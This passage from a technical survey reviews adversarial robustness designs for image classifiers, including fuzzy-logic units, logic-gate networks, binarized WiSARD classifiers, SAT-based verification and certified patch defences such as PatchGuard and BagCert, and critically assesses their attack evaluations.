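Yadav and colleagues also tested random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel with many randomly chosen waves across input space. Each wave responds over the whole space, so no unit is local, but together the waves approximate a response that is high only near a stored example. The Gaussian version was fragile with few waves, but its robustness rose steadily as they added more, until it often exceeded that of ordinary neural networks. The gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. This suggests that a classifier can gain the robustness of a Gaussian kernel without any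 local units, provided its overall response is local.

The Laplacian kernel, which has a sharper peak, gave a different result. Its random-feature version stayed highly accurate under gradient attacks even at very large budgets, but the gradient-free attack reduced its accuracy substantially. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the very high-frequency waves that the Laplacian kernel requires, which make the gradient unreliable beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

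## Building a network from fuzzy-logic operations

De Alfaro's And and Or units compare an input with a stored pattern. Le's 2019 network, the source of the noise tests described earlier, starts from logical formulas instead. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. "A and B" usually takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" takes the larger.

### Classes as formulas over concepts

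Le treats a classifier as a hierarchy of formulas. Pixels define simple concepts, simple concepts define richer ones, and those define the classes, as in

$$\text{class}_2 \leftarrow (\text{concept}_2 \land \text{concept}_4) \lor \text{concept}_3$$

Here $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". Each AND narrows a concept to fewer inputs, while each OR lets a concept cover things that look different, such as robins, ostriches and penguins. Alternating the two should keep every region small while letting one class have several separate regions, unlike the connected regions that Nguyen and colleagues described. Le never measured whether the regions became separate. The ordinary network in the comparison could already have had separate regions, because its first layer applies sixteen filters across the image and is far wider than the 784-pixel input.

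A truth value should also stop rising once there is enough evidence. Le therefore replaced ReLU with a rectified logarithm, ReLog:

$$\mathrm{ReLog}(z;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\big(\beta \max(z,0) + 1\big)$$

For positive $z$ its slope is $1/(1+\beta z)$, which shrinks slowly enough for training to work. As $\beta$ approaches 0, ReLog becomes ReLU.

ReLog never levels off, so it slows the growth of confidence along a ray without stopping it. Suppose one class's logit is the output of a unit with weighted sum $t$, and the only other class's logit stays at 0. At $t = 10$, the first class has a probability of 0.99995 with ReLU but 0.82 using ReLog with $\beta = 2$. At $t = 100$, the ReLog probability rises to 0.93.

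### What a minimum resists

If an attacker raises $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ each, their sum rises by $n\epsilon$ but their minimum rises by only $\epsilon$. As Tanay and Griffin pointed out, the sum's normal signal may also grow with $n$, so this difference alone doesn't make the minimum safer. The minimum is safer when the answer depends on every input being on.

Suppose a unit should output yes when all 25 of its inputs are 1 and no when any is 0. A linear unit can do this by checking whether the sum of its inputs exceeds 24.5, but lowering every input by just over 0.02 then turns a yes into a no. A unit that checks whether its smallest input exceeds 0.5 withstands any change smaller than 0.5 per input.

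*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives this idea a theoretical basis. It proves that standard networks with bounded sensitivity can certify only limited max-norm robustness on discrete data. Order statistics, such as the minimum, maximum and median, help overcome this limitation. The paper builds them into SortNet, a generalisation of the max-norm distance networks that Zhang and colleagues used, and reports better certified robustness than earlier networks with bounded sensitivity.

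A minimum is also bad at pooling weak evidence, which can help robustness. In the earlier example, each of 784 noisy pixels was slightly brighter in one class than in the other, and their sum predicted the class 99.7% of the time. A threshold on their minimum would be right only a little over 60% of the time, so a network would gain little accuracy by learning this fragile pattern. The drawback is that one badly corrupted input can switch the unit off.

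Le's units don't take the minimum of individual pixels, however. In the experiments, each unit took the smaller of two weighted sums, did this for four such pairs, and output the largest of the four results:

$$u(x) = \max_{i \in \{1,2,3,4\}} \min\big(a_i^\top x,\ b_i^\top x\big)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two lists of weights in pair $i$. Each sum still adds up small changes over all its inputs, so a change of at most $\epsilon$ is no longer guaranteed.

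A min unit still gives some protection because it is harder to switch on than a single sum, though it is no harder to switch off. Suppose two sums each read 784 pixels with weights of size 0.05, and their weights have the same sign at half of the pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can move either sum by 3.92 but can raise both together by only 1.96. If the sums start out equal, the attacker can therefore raise their minimum by only 1.96, but can still lower it by 3.92 because that requires lowering only one sum. A max unit is the reverse, harder to switch off but no harder to switch on.

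### Ellipses, tight margins and ten separate answers

Two weighted sums can't enclose a bounded region. The inputs that make both positive form a wedge that extends forever. Enclosing a region in the 25 dimensions of a 5 by 5 patch takes at least 26 linear boundaries. To avoid needing so many, Le tried elliptical units, which add squared terms:

$$z = \sum_i w'_i x_i^2 + \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad w'_i \le 0$$

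With a single input and the values $w' = -1$, $w = 1.2$ and $b = -0.27$, this equals $0.09 - (x - 0.6)^2$, which is positive only between 0.3 and 0.9. When every $w'_i$ is negative, the positive region is an ellipsoid, and ReLog outputs zero outside it. An elliptical unit can replace a min unit but not a max unit, because a concept may need several ellipsoids.

Regularisation also had to change. The usual penalty on large weights moves a unit's boundary away from the examples it accepts, whereas Le wanted a way to pull it closer. The "max-fit" penalty includes the bias:

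$$r = \frac{\gamma}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i| + \gamma' b$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs, and $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ set the strength of each part. A unit with one weight of 1 and a bias of −1 switches on at $x = 1$, so an accepted input at $x = 3$ has a margin of 2. Lowering the bias to −2 moves the boundary to $x = 2$ and halves the margin. A tighter region excludes more noise, but a smaller change can push a real image out of it.

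Le replaced the softmax output with ten independent sigmoids, one per class, so the network can give every class a low probability. To teach it when to do so, Le overlaid pairs of training images from different classes and set the target for every class to zero. These negative examples are easy to make, but an overlaid 3 and 7 still consists of digit strokes and lies between two familiar classes, whereas random noise is far from all of them.

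### Starting from a ReLU network

Networks built directly from elliptical and logarithmic units trained poorly. Some stayed near chance from the first epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and others lost much of their accuracy midway. Le solved this by starting with a ReLU network and gradually introducing the new parts:

$$z = \alpha_t \sum_i w'_i x_i^2 + \alpha_t \gamma + \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

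The factor $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and a similar factor multiplies $\beta$ in ReLog. The squared terms are negative and could switch many units off. A unit that is off gets no gradient to turn it back on. The added constant $\gamma$, set to 1, offsets this. If training accuracy halved within an epoch, the procedure returned to a saved copy of the network and trained it for five more epochs before increasing the nonlinearity again.

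The finished networks used their squared terms. In the MNIST network, the median weight on the squared terms was 1.75 times the size of the median weight on the linear terms in one elliptical layer and 10.76 times in the other.

### Noise rejection

The table gives clean accuracy and the share of noise images rejected at the threshold of one half used earlier. "New architecture" means ReLog, max units, elliptical units and the margin penalty. "Negative training" means sigmoid outputs and overlaid images.

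| Network | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, noise rejected | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, noise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 99% | 22% | 75% | 0% |
| ReLU, negative training | 100% | 27% | – | – |
| New architecture | 99% | 81% | 77% | 5% |
| New architecture, negative training | 95% | 92% | 63% | 17% |

On MNIST, most of the gain came from the architecture. Negative training barely helped a ReLU network, and adding it to the new architecture lowered clean accuracy by four percentage points. The 81% is an average over ten training runs, and the wide spread between runs suggests that most of the networks rejected nearly all the noise while one or two rejected almost none.

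The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker, although they include some improvement that the rejection rate doesn't show. The architecture lowered the average top probability on noise from 1.00 to 0.59, which is still above the threshold of 0.5. The average on real photographs was 0.84. Negative training raised the rejection rate to 17% but brought the two averages closer together, at 0.64 on noise and 0.75 on photographs. By this measure, negative training made the network less clearly local, and it also lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

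### The version that rejects noise best fails under attack

Le attacked successive versions of the network, and the table shows their accuracies on MNIST. Each row adds one component to the row above, except that elliptical units replace min units. All the attacks have a budget of 0.3 except Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a small Euclidean change that causes an error. SPSA is the gradient-free attack.

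| Version | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 99% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| + ReLog | 99% | 30% | 1% | 19% | 37% |
| + max units | 99% | 42% | 3% | 23% | 44% |
| + min units | 99% | 66% | 16% | 31% | 52% |
| Elliptical instead of min | 93% | 58% | 2% | 47% | 22% |
| + margin penalty | 99% | 35% | 2% | 19% | 35% |
| + sigmoid outputs | 98% | 56% | 16% | 26% | 42% |
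| + overlaid images | 96% | 24% | 0% | 12% | 14% |

Min units raised accuracy under iterated FGSM from 3% to 16%. Sigmoid outputs later produced a similar rise, from 2% to 16%, but the overlaid images removed that gain. The complete design, which was best at rejecting noise, ended at 0%, the same as the ordinary network. The version with min units did better than the complete design under every attack, but the noise test did not include it.

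Overlaid images may have made the network more sensitive to faint traces of a second digit, which an attacker can easily add. The accuracies also don't measure how confident the network was in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network made many errors under attack, but with very low confidence, and a network with sigmoid outputs could do the same. Le would have had to measure accuracy on accepted inputs to find out.

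On CIFAR-10, min units raised accuracy under one-step FGSM from 12% to 24%, but they didn't help against iterated FGSM, where no version exceeded 3%. The attack budget was again 0.3, well above the usual 8/255 (about 0.03). Le rescaled the pixels before training, so the change may have been smaller in ordinary pixel values, but it was probably still well above the usual budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the design would perform at 8/255.

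### Do min units refute the linearity hypothesis?

Le argues that the linearity hypothesis can't explain these results. A network with min and max units is still linear over wide regions, yet min units helped a great deal and max units only a little. Replacing min units with elliptical units, which are curved everywhere, lowered accuracy under four of five attacks.

Le instead looks at how much the output changes over a small but finite step, $f(x + \Delta_x) - f(x)$. A min unit changes less over such a step if the input is near where its two sums are equal, because the other sum takes over and limits the rise. A max unit can change more or less. This fits the calculation with the two 784-pixel sums. It is consistent with the idea that sums magnify small changes, but it counts against the stronger claim that any locally linear network must be vulnerable.

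The comparison has other weaknesses. Elliptical units also cut clean accuracy from 99% to 93%, which Le attributes to difficult training. A unit with both operations has eight sets of weights, twice as many as a unit with only max, so the extra capacity could explain part of the benefit. Le's significance tests compare batches of test images and don't account for differences between training runs, which were very large in the noise experiment.

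### Five steps are too few to rule out masking

Le gives two reasons to doubt that gradient masking caused the gains. All the networks learned through ordinary backpropagation, so their gradients must be useful. Single-step and gradient-free attacks also generally did no better than the iterated gradient attacks, as one would expect without masking.

Successful training is weak evidence that a network's input gradients are useful to an attacker. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over many images, while a gradient-based attack needs the gradient with respect to a single image. The k-winners-take-all networks also trained well by backpropagation, but their input gradients were nearly useless for attacks.

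The pattern of attack results is better evidence. Iterated FGSM was the strongest attack on almost every version, including the one with min units. But it ran for only five steps, far fewer than such attacks usually need to converge, and SPSA ran for only 50. A longer search could easily reduce the reported accuracies of 16% to zero.

Min units can cause a short attack to miss useful pixel changes. In the example with two equal sums, FGSM follows the gradient of only one. It raises that sum by 3.92, but half of the pixel changes raise the other sum and half lower it, so the other sum and the minimum stay the same. Changing only the pixels where the weights agree would raise the minimum by 1.96. An attack with several steps can find this change by alternating between the sums, but a network with thousands of min units may need many more than five steps. A re-test should use a soft minimum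 for the gradient, with hundreds of steps and several random starts.

The standard Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so a successful search can always turn one digit into another. Any accuracy above zero therefore means that the search failed on some digits. It failed on 31% of them for the min-unit version and 47% for the elliptical one. Le also set up attacks to match those of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, whose RBF networks did significantly better on MNIST. That evaluation used too few steps as well, so neither design has been shown to be robust.

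### Learning a circuit of logic gates

Later designs replace weighted sums with true Boolean operations, whose inputs and outputs are only 0 or 1. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen et al., 2022) builds networks from gates such as AND and XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1). Each gate takes two bits, which have four possible combinations. A gate can output 0 or 1 for each combination, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible gates.

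Training has to choose among them, but neither a gate nor the choice of gate has a useful gradient. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) explains the solution. During training, inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, and smooth formulas stand in for the gates:

$$x_1 \land x_2 \to x_1 x_2, \qquad x_1 \lor x_2 \to x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

Each unit holds 16 adjustable numbers, which softmax turns into a probability for each gate. The unit outputs the average of all 16 gates' results, weighted by these probabilities. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72 and OR gives 0.98. If the probabilities are 70% for AND and 30% for OR, the unit outputs 0.80. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate and works with bits. In this example, both inputs would become 1, and so would the output.

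The finished circuit is fast enough that Petersen and colleagues classified more than a million MNIST images per second on one processor core. But training is slow. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning CIFAR-10 can take days to weeks. The finished circuit can also behave differently from the smooth network it came from, as the change from 0.80 to 1 shows.

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) traces these problems, and the vanishing gradients of deep circuits, to how each gate stores its choice of logic operation. A two-input gate needs only four numbers, one for each combination of inputs. Using only these four makes the model four times smaller and requires 8.5 times fewer training steps, with similar accuracy on CIFAR-100.

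Each gate in such a circuit represents an exact logical condition, so it is easy to inspect. But a class's score is usually a count of votes from many gates, which is a distributed code. The circuit also has no built-in way to reject noise. On random bits, an AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time and an XOR gate half the time, so noise still produces votes.

### Crossing a threshold on purpose

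Images must be converted to bits before a logic circuit can process them. A common method, thermometer encoding, compares each pixel with several thresholds. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 1110. A change that crosses no threshold has no effect on the circuit, so the circuit might seem robust.

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas et al., 2026) tested this on WiSARD, a 1980s classifier closely related to logic-gate networks. WiSARD uses lookup tables, which store an output for every combination of input bits. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati et al., 2026) explains that a table with two input bits can represent any of the 16 gates, and that larger tables can represent more complex conditions.

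In the main WiSARD network, each class has 50 tables, and each table reads 48 bits. During training, each table records every pattern its bits form in the class's images. Given a new image, a table outputs 1 only if its bits exactly match a recorded pattern, and the network picks the class with the most matches. Each table therefore computes an OR over stored patterns, each of which is an AND of 48 bits, which makes it a very local unit.

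This structure gives a simple proof of robustness. Count the tables that read at least one bit whose threshold lies within $\epsilon$ of its pixel, and call the number $q$. An attack can cost the correct class at most $q$ matches and give a rival at most $q$ more, so the answer is safe if

$$\Delta > 2q$$

where $\Delta$ is the correct class's lead. If the correct class has 40 matches and the next has 25, the answer is safe as long as at most seven tables can change. Coutinho and colleagues use the rule to explain their attack results and don't report a certified accuracy.

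Random changes of 0.1 per pixel lowered the network's accuracy only from 94.80% to 94.71%. A deliberate search did far more damage. In each of up to 5,000 attempts, it moved one pixel just across a neighbouring threshold and used the class scores to decide whether to keep the move. The total change was limited to a Euclidean distance of 3.

| Thresholds per pixel | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% |
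| 2 | 75.5% |
| 4 | 90.0% |
| 6 | 95.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0% throughout, so the extra thresholds barely improved it. They made the network less robust because a lower threshold lets the attacker switch more black pixels with the same budget. The attacker can switch 36 with a single threshold at 0.5, but 441 with six evenly spaced thresholds, the lowest of which is at 1/7.

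The classifier looked much safer under attacks transferred from an ordinary network. Coutinho and colleagues trained a small network to imitate WiSARD, attacked it with a max-norm budget of 0.15, and tested the successful examples on WiSARD. With one threshold per pixel, at most 8.7% of those examples also fooled WiSARD. As with k-winners-take-all, transfer attacks are too weak to support a robustness claim.

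Poorly placed thresholds can make a logic-based classifier fragile even to random noise. BTHOWeN, a relative of WiSARD, concentrates its thresholds around each pixel's average value. For a pixel with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, four thresholds fall between 0.75 and 0.85, so a change of 0.1 can cross all four. Random changes of 0.1 per pixel reduced BTHOWeN's accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds and everything else unchanged, the same noise moved accuracy from 94.16% to 94.33%.

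Pure noise would match very few of WiSARD's stored patterns, so the classifier could probably reject it by requiring a minimum number of matches. Coutinho and colleagues added noise only to real digits and didn't test this.

Other 2026 papers report that logic networks tolerate random faults, which is a separate property from adversarial robustness. Bacellar and colleagues flipped bits in the networks' stored parameters, which tests resistance to failing hardware. *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks* (2026) flipped input bits instead. With about 10% of the bits flipped, a logic network had a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of about 47%, compared with 36% for a conventional low-precision network. But the logic network received 1,400 threshold bits, while the conventional one received 14 eight-bit numbers. This difference in encoding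 could account for much of the advantage, because flipping one bit can change an eight-bit number by half of its range, while each threshold bit carries far less information.

### Exact proofs and their cost

Because a logic network is a Boolean formula, a SAT solver can check it exactly. A SAT solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that none exist. To check an image, the solver searches for an input within the budget that changes the network's answer. Any such input is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the image is safe from every attack within the budget.

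Suppose a class has the formula $(a \land b) \lor c$, where each letter is a pixel compared with 0.5, and the pixels are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. With a budget of 0.2, only $b$ can change, but turning it off makes the formula false, so the image isn't safe. With a budget of 0.05, no bit can change, which immediately proves that the image is safe.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies this method to logic-gate networks. It checks global robustness, which covers all possible inputs, not just those near a test example. The paper tests only tabular data and leaves images to future work, so it doesn't show how robust these circuits are on the usual image benchmarks.

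*Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (2023) did check digit classifiers, in which AND formulas vote for or against each class. The solver had up to 300 seconds for each of 200 MNIST images. For one model, it settled all 200 at the smallest perturbation limit and proved 171 robust. At three times that limit, it settled 162 and proved 45 robust. At five times, it settled 124, and none were robust. For the hardest model to check, it settled only seven images at the middle limit and none at the largest. Exact logic made it possible to check these classifiers, but most of their answers proved not to be robust beyond very small changes.

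Smaller units make the proofs faster. *Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) introduced convolutional filters that read at most 16 bits and output one. Each filter is a small ordinary network with real-valued weights, so gradient descent can train it. After training, a computer tries every possible input to the filter, up to $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ of them, in less than a millisecond and replaces the filter with an exact formula. In one example, a filter with 20 learned weights was equivalent to "the fourth bit is on and the other three are off".

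The network reached 70.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after less than an hour of training, about eight points more than Petersen and colleagues' circuit, and 41% on ImageNet. Checking one image took about 10 milliseconds, compared with about 100 seconds for a leading verifier on conventional networks. These times don't measure how often the answer is "safe". Benamira and colleagues found their network faster to check at every budget than binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, but more robust only at small budgets.

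No design of this kind can guarantee fast proofs in general. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that any Boolean formula can be turned into a binarised network that has an adversarial example exactly when the formula can be made true. The attacker in this proof may set each covered pixel to any value. Checking robustness against such an attacker is therefore NP-complete, so no method is fast on every network unless P = NP. The same is true of logic-gate networks, since gates can express any formula directly. Benamira and colleagues' proofs are fast only because the networks they trained have compact formulas, and a larger network for harder images may not have one.

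## Limiting how much of the image each unit sees

When receptive fields are small, an adversarial patch can affect only a few units, and a designer can count how many. The designer can use this count to prove robustness to every patch of a given size, but not to faint changes spread over the whole image.

### Classifying an image from small squares

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, designed BagNet to make a network's decisions easier to explain. They replaced most of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field because each combines the previous layer's outputs at only one position. The three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, have receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

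At each position, BagNet computes 2,048 features from its small square of pixels, and a linear classifier turns them into one local score per class. The logit for class $c$ is the average of its local scores $u_{c,i}$ over all $N$ positions:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_{c,i}$$

ResNet-50 also averages its features over positions before a linear last layer. Applying the linear layer before averaging gives the same result, so one can compute class scores at each position for ResNet-50 too, but each score depends on the whole image. BagNet is local only in its connections. Its 2,048 features can still form a distributed code, and any of them can contribute to many classes.

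Each local score comes from a known square of the image, so it is easy to see what the network relies on. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs are holding up the fish. This is a real example of the problem that Gale and colleagues illustrated with blue sky and tanks. Small receptive fields make such a shortcut visible but don't stop the network from learning it.

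The design lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, BagNet-33 ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of images, and BagNet-17 did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The loss in ordinary accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, depends partly on training. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reported 56.5% for BagNet-17 and 76.1% for ResNet-50. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), using a newer training recipe, reported 67.3% for BagNet-17, 73.0% for BagNet-33 and 80.1% for ResNet-50. BagNets are also slower, because they shrink the image less from layer to layer. Brendel and Bethge's versions processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

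### Counting the scores a patch can reach

Suppose a patch is $p$ pixels wide, each receptive field is $r$ pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start $s$ pixels apart. A field overlaps the patch only if it starts at one of $p + r - 1$ consecutive pixels. Since fields start only every $s$ pixels, the number of local scores the patch can change along each side is at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

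where the brackets mean rounding up. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, and BagNet-17, with its 17-pixel fields and spacing of 8, this gives $48/8 = 6$. BagNet-17 has a 26 by 26 grid of local scores for each class, so the patch can change at most 36 of 676, or about 5%. The other 640 keep exactly the values they had on the clean image. With BagNet-33, the patch can reach 64 of 576, or 11%.

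A ResNet-50 receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, so a patch anywhere can affect every local score. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels. They tried only five random patch positions per image, but the network misclassified 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack raised the share of positions whose local scores favoured a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%. Some positions still favoured the correct class, probably because a patch far from the centre of a receptive field has little influence on that field's score.

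### Why a small field is not enough

Averaging lets a few extreme local scores outweigh all the others. Suppose the 640 scores that a patch can't reach favour the correct class by 2 each, or 1,280 in total. If the attacker makes the other 36 favour a wrong class by 36 each, the wrong class gains 1,296 and wins. An ordinary BagNet doesn't limit the size of its local scores, so *PatchCURE* lists a certified accuracy of zero for BagNets with no added defence. In the attacks on ResNet-50, successful patches tended to produce abnormally large scores for the wrong class.

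PatchGuard therefore replaces the average with a procedure called robust masking. For a patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels and BagNet-17, it works as follows:

1. Set all negative local scores to zero.
2. For each class, find the 6 by 6 window of positions with the highest total score.
3. Remove that window and add up the class's remaining scores.
4. Choose the class with the highest remaining total.

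If an attacker produces very large scores for a wrong class in one window, step 3 removes them. Smaller scores may escape removal but add too little. The procedure also removes a window from every class on clean images, but this does little harm because the evidence for a class usually comes from many positions. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, removing a 6 by 6 window lowered BagNet-17's accuracy from 95.9% to 95.8%, averaged over all possible windows.

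### The proof

Removing the window with the highest total leaves a smaller remainder than removing any other window. The final score of class $c$ is therefore

$$s_c = \min_{v} \sum_{i \notin v} u_{c,i}$$

where $v$ ranges over all windows. Let $a$ be the window of scores that the patch can change. For a wrong class, $s_c$ can't exceed the total outside $a$, because $a$ is one of the windows in the minimum. The attacker can't change any score outside $a$, so this limit holds however large the scores inside it become.

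For the correct class $y$, the attacker can do no worse than set every score inside $a$ to zero. The defence may then remove another window of genuine evidence, which leaves at least

$$\min_{v} \sum_{i \notin a \cup v} u_{y,i}$$

If this is greater than every wrong class's limit, no patch at that position can change the answer. The defence certifies the image when this holds for every possible position of $a$.

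Suppose the correct class has a total score of 100, with 12 in the window the patch can reach and at most 15 in any window of what remains. Losing both leaves at least 73. If no wrong class has more than 70 outside the patch's window, the patch cannot change the answer. The proof depends on step 1, because if scores could be negative, the attacker could reduce the correct class's total without limit.

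For a patch covering 2% of the pixels, PatchGuard had a clean accuracy of 95.0% and a certified accuracy of 86.7% on ImageNette. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, they were 54.6% and 26.0%. During the last 20 epochs of training, Xiang and colleagues removed the window with the most evidence for the correct class from each image, so the network learned to use evidence from elsewhere. Without this step, certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 13.3%.

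The best field size depends on the patch and the data:

| Field width | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified (2% patch) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified (6.2% patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 96.3% | 86.0% | 87.9% | 20.6% |
| 17 pixels | 95.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 26.8% |
| 9 pixels | 91.8% | 82.8% | 75.0% | 37.5% |

A larger receptive field lets each local score use more of the object, but it also lets the patch affect more scores. Xiang and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 192 by 192 pixels. On these images, the smallest field worked best against this large patch but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. On ImageNette, the two larger fields gave nearly the same certified accuracy, so the 33-pixel field may be the better choice.

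### Clipping, voting and training for the proof

Clipped BagNet, another design from 2020, limits each local score instead of removing a window. It replaces a score $u$ with $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. At each position the patch reaches, the worst outcome is −1 for the correct class and 1 for a rival. If the patch reaches $k$ positions, it can't change the prediction when the correct class leads every rival by more than $2k$ over the remaining positions, which is 72 for $k = 36$.

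Derandomised smoothing, by Levine and Feizi, obtains small receptive fields without changing the network's filters. The network classifies one narrow band or small block of the image at a time, and each piece counts for one vote. If a patch can touch at most $k$ pieces, it cannot change the answer when the correct class leads by more than $2k$ votes. Coutinho and colleagues' proof for lookup tables uses the same rule. Derandomised smoothing is slow because it runs the network once for every piece. On ImageNette, it took 388 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 for BagNet-17.

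The $2k$ rule also doesn't depend on where the votes are. Xiang and colleagues give an example with eleven votes in a row, CCWCCWCCWCC, where C is a vote for the correct class and W a vote for a wrong one. The correct class leads 8 to 3. If a patch can change three votes, the rule requires a lead of more than six, so it can't certify the image. But the three votes must be neighbours, and any three neighbours include a W. The attacker can flip at most two correct votes, so the correct class still wins 6 to 5.

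Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, built this observation into BagCert. A BagCert network resembles a BagNet, but a step function turns each local score into a vote $v_{c,i}$ of 0 or 1. A position may vote for several classes or for none. The answer is safe if, for every wrong class $c$ and every window $a$ that a patch can reach,

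$$\sum_{i \notin a} \big(v_{y,i} - v_{c,i}\big) > |a|$$

where $|a|$ is the number of positions in the window. In the example, the correct class leads by 6 to 2 outside any group of three, and 4 is more than 3. On ImageNet, changing from the $2k$ rule to this one raised BagCert's certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9% without any change to the network.

Metzen and Yatsura also trained the network directly for a large lead. The loss falls as the average lead over the strongest wrong class grows, until the lead reaches a chosen margin. They computed gradients using the slope of a sigmoid in place of the step function's. On CIFAR-10, their best network had a clean accuracy of 86% and a certified accuracy of 60% against 5 by 5 patches. PatchGuard's version with BagNet-17 reached 83.9% and 47.3%. Certifying all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 788 seconds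 for derandomised smoothing with small blocks.

The results for ImageNet, with a patch of 2% of the pixels, come from Xiang and colleagues' comparison in *PatchCURE*:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

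A defence that performs best against square patches can still be weak against other shapes. One version of derandomised smoothing for CIFAR-10 uses vertical bands 4 pixels wide. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel tall can touch $24 + 4 - 1 = 27$ of the 32 bands, although it covers less of the image than a 5 by 5 square. Metzen and Yatsura found that such patches reduced the method's certified accuracy almost to zero, while BagCert stayed at 40% or more for every rectangle of 24 pixels. An attacker has no reason to prefer squares, so a designer should check wide and tall patches before relying on bands.

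These proofs also assume the attacker can set every reachable score to its worst value. Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert with a 100-step PGD search for the contents of a patch and found that scores near the edge of the reachable window were much harder to flip. Networks with slightly larger receptive fields therefore did better under attack than their certified accuracy suggested. The attack tried only one patch position per image, so the networks' true accuracy under attack could be lower. Still, a designer who looks only at certified accuracy may choose a smaller field than necessary.

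### Small changes reach every score

All these proofs depend on most local scores staying the same. A patch of 192 by 192 pixels reaches all 26 positions along each side of BagNet-17's grid, and PatchGuard then does no better than guessing. A max-norm attacker with a budget of 8/255 also reaches every position, with changes that a person can hardly see.

Brendel and Bethge show that if several changes to an image are more than a receptive field's width apart, their effects on a BagNet's logits add up. This makes the network easy to explain, but it also lets an attacker combine many weak changes. If small changes lower the correct class's lead by 0.5 at each of the 676 positions, the average lead also falls by 0.5. Robust masking removes 36 positions from each class but leaves the other 640, where the lead is still 0.5 lower. Clipping doesn't help much either, because none of the scores has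 to become extreme.

Each of BagNet-17's local scores depends on only 867 inputs, compared with 150,528 for the whole image, but it also draws on less evidence, so it isn't necessarily more robust. Neighbouring receptive fields overlap, so an attacker may have to compromise when brightening a shared pixel would help the attack on one score but hinder it on another. This could make an attack somewhat harder, but it doesn't guarantee robustness.

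Scattered pixels can reach far more local scores than a patch can. A single pixel can lie in three BagNet-17 fields in each direction, or nine in total, so 81 pixels spaced 24 apart can reach all 676 local scores, although they make up only 0.16% of the image. A 32 by 32 patch contains 1,024 pixels but reaches only 36 scores because the pixels are all in one place. An attack with the 81 scattered pixels might still fail, since many of them would be at the edges of fields, where their influence is weak, but a proof that counts the scores an attacker can reach no longer rules it out.

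The PatchGuard and BagCert evaluations test only patch attacks, so neither supports a claim about robust accuracy at 8/255. To support such a claim, a designer would have to attack the finished defence with PGD over the whole image. For BagCert, the attack should replace the step function with a smooth substitute. For PatchGuard, it should account for the window that the defence removes for each class.

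### Five wheels and no bicycle

Small receptive fields don't make a network less confident on images that belong to no class. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. No local score depends on enough of the image to reflect whether the wheels are attached to a frame, so it is easy to construct a fooling example from a jumble of familiar parts. PatchGuard doesn't change this, since it still picks the class with the most remaining evidence.

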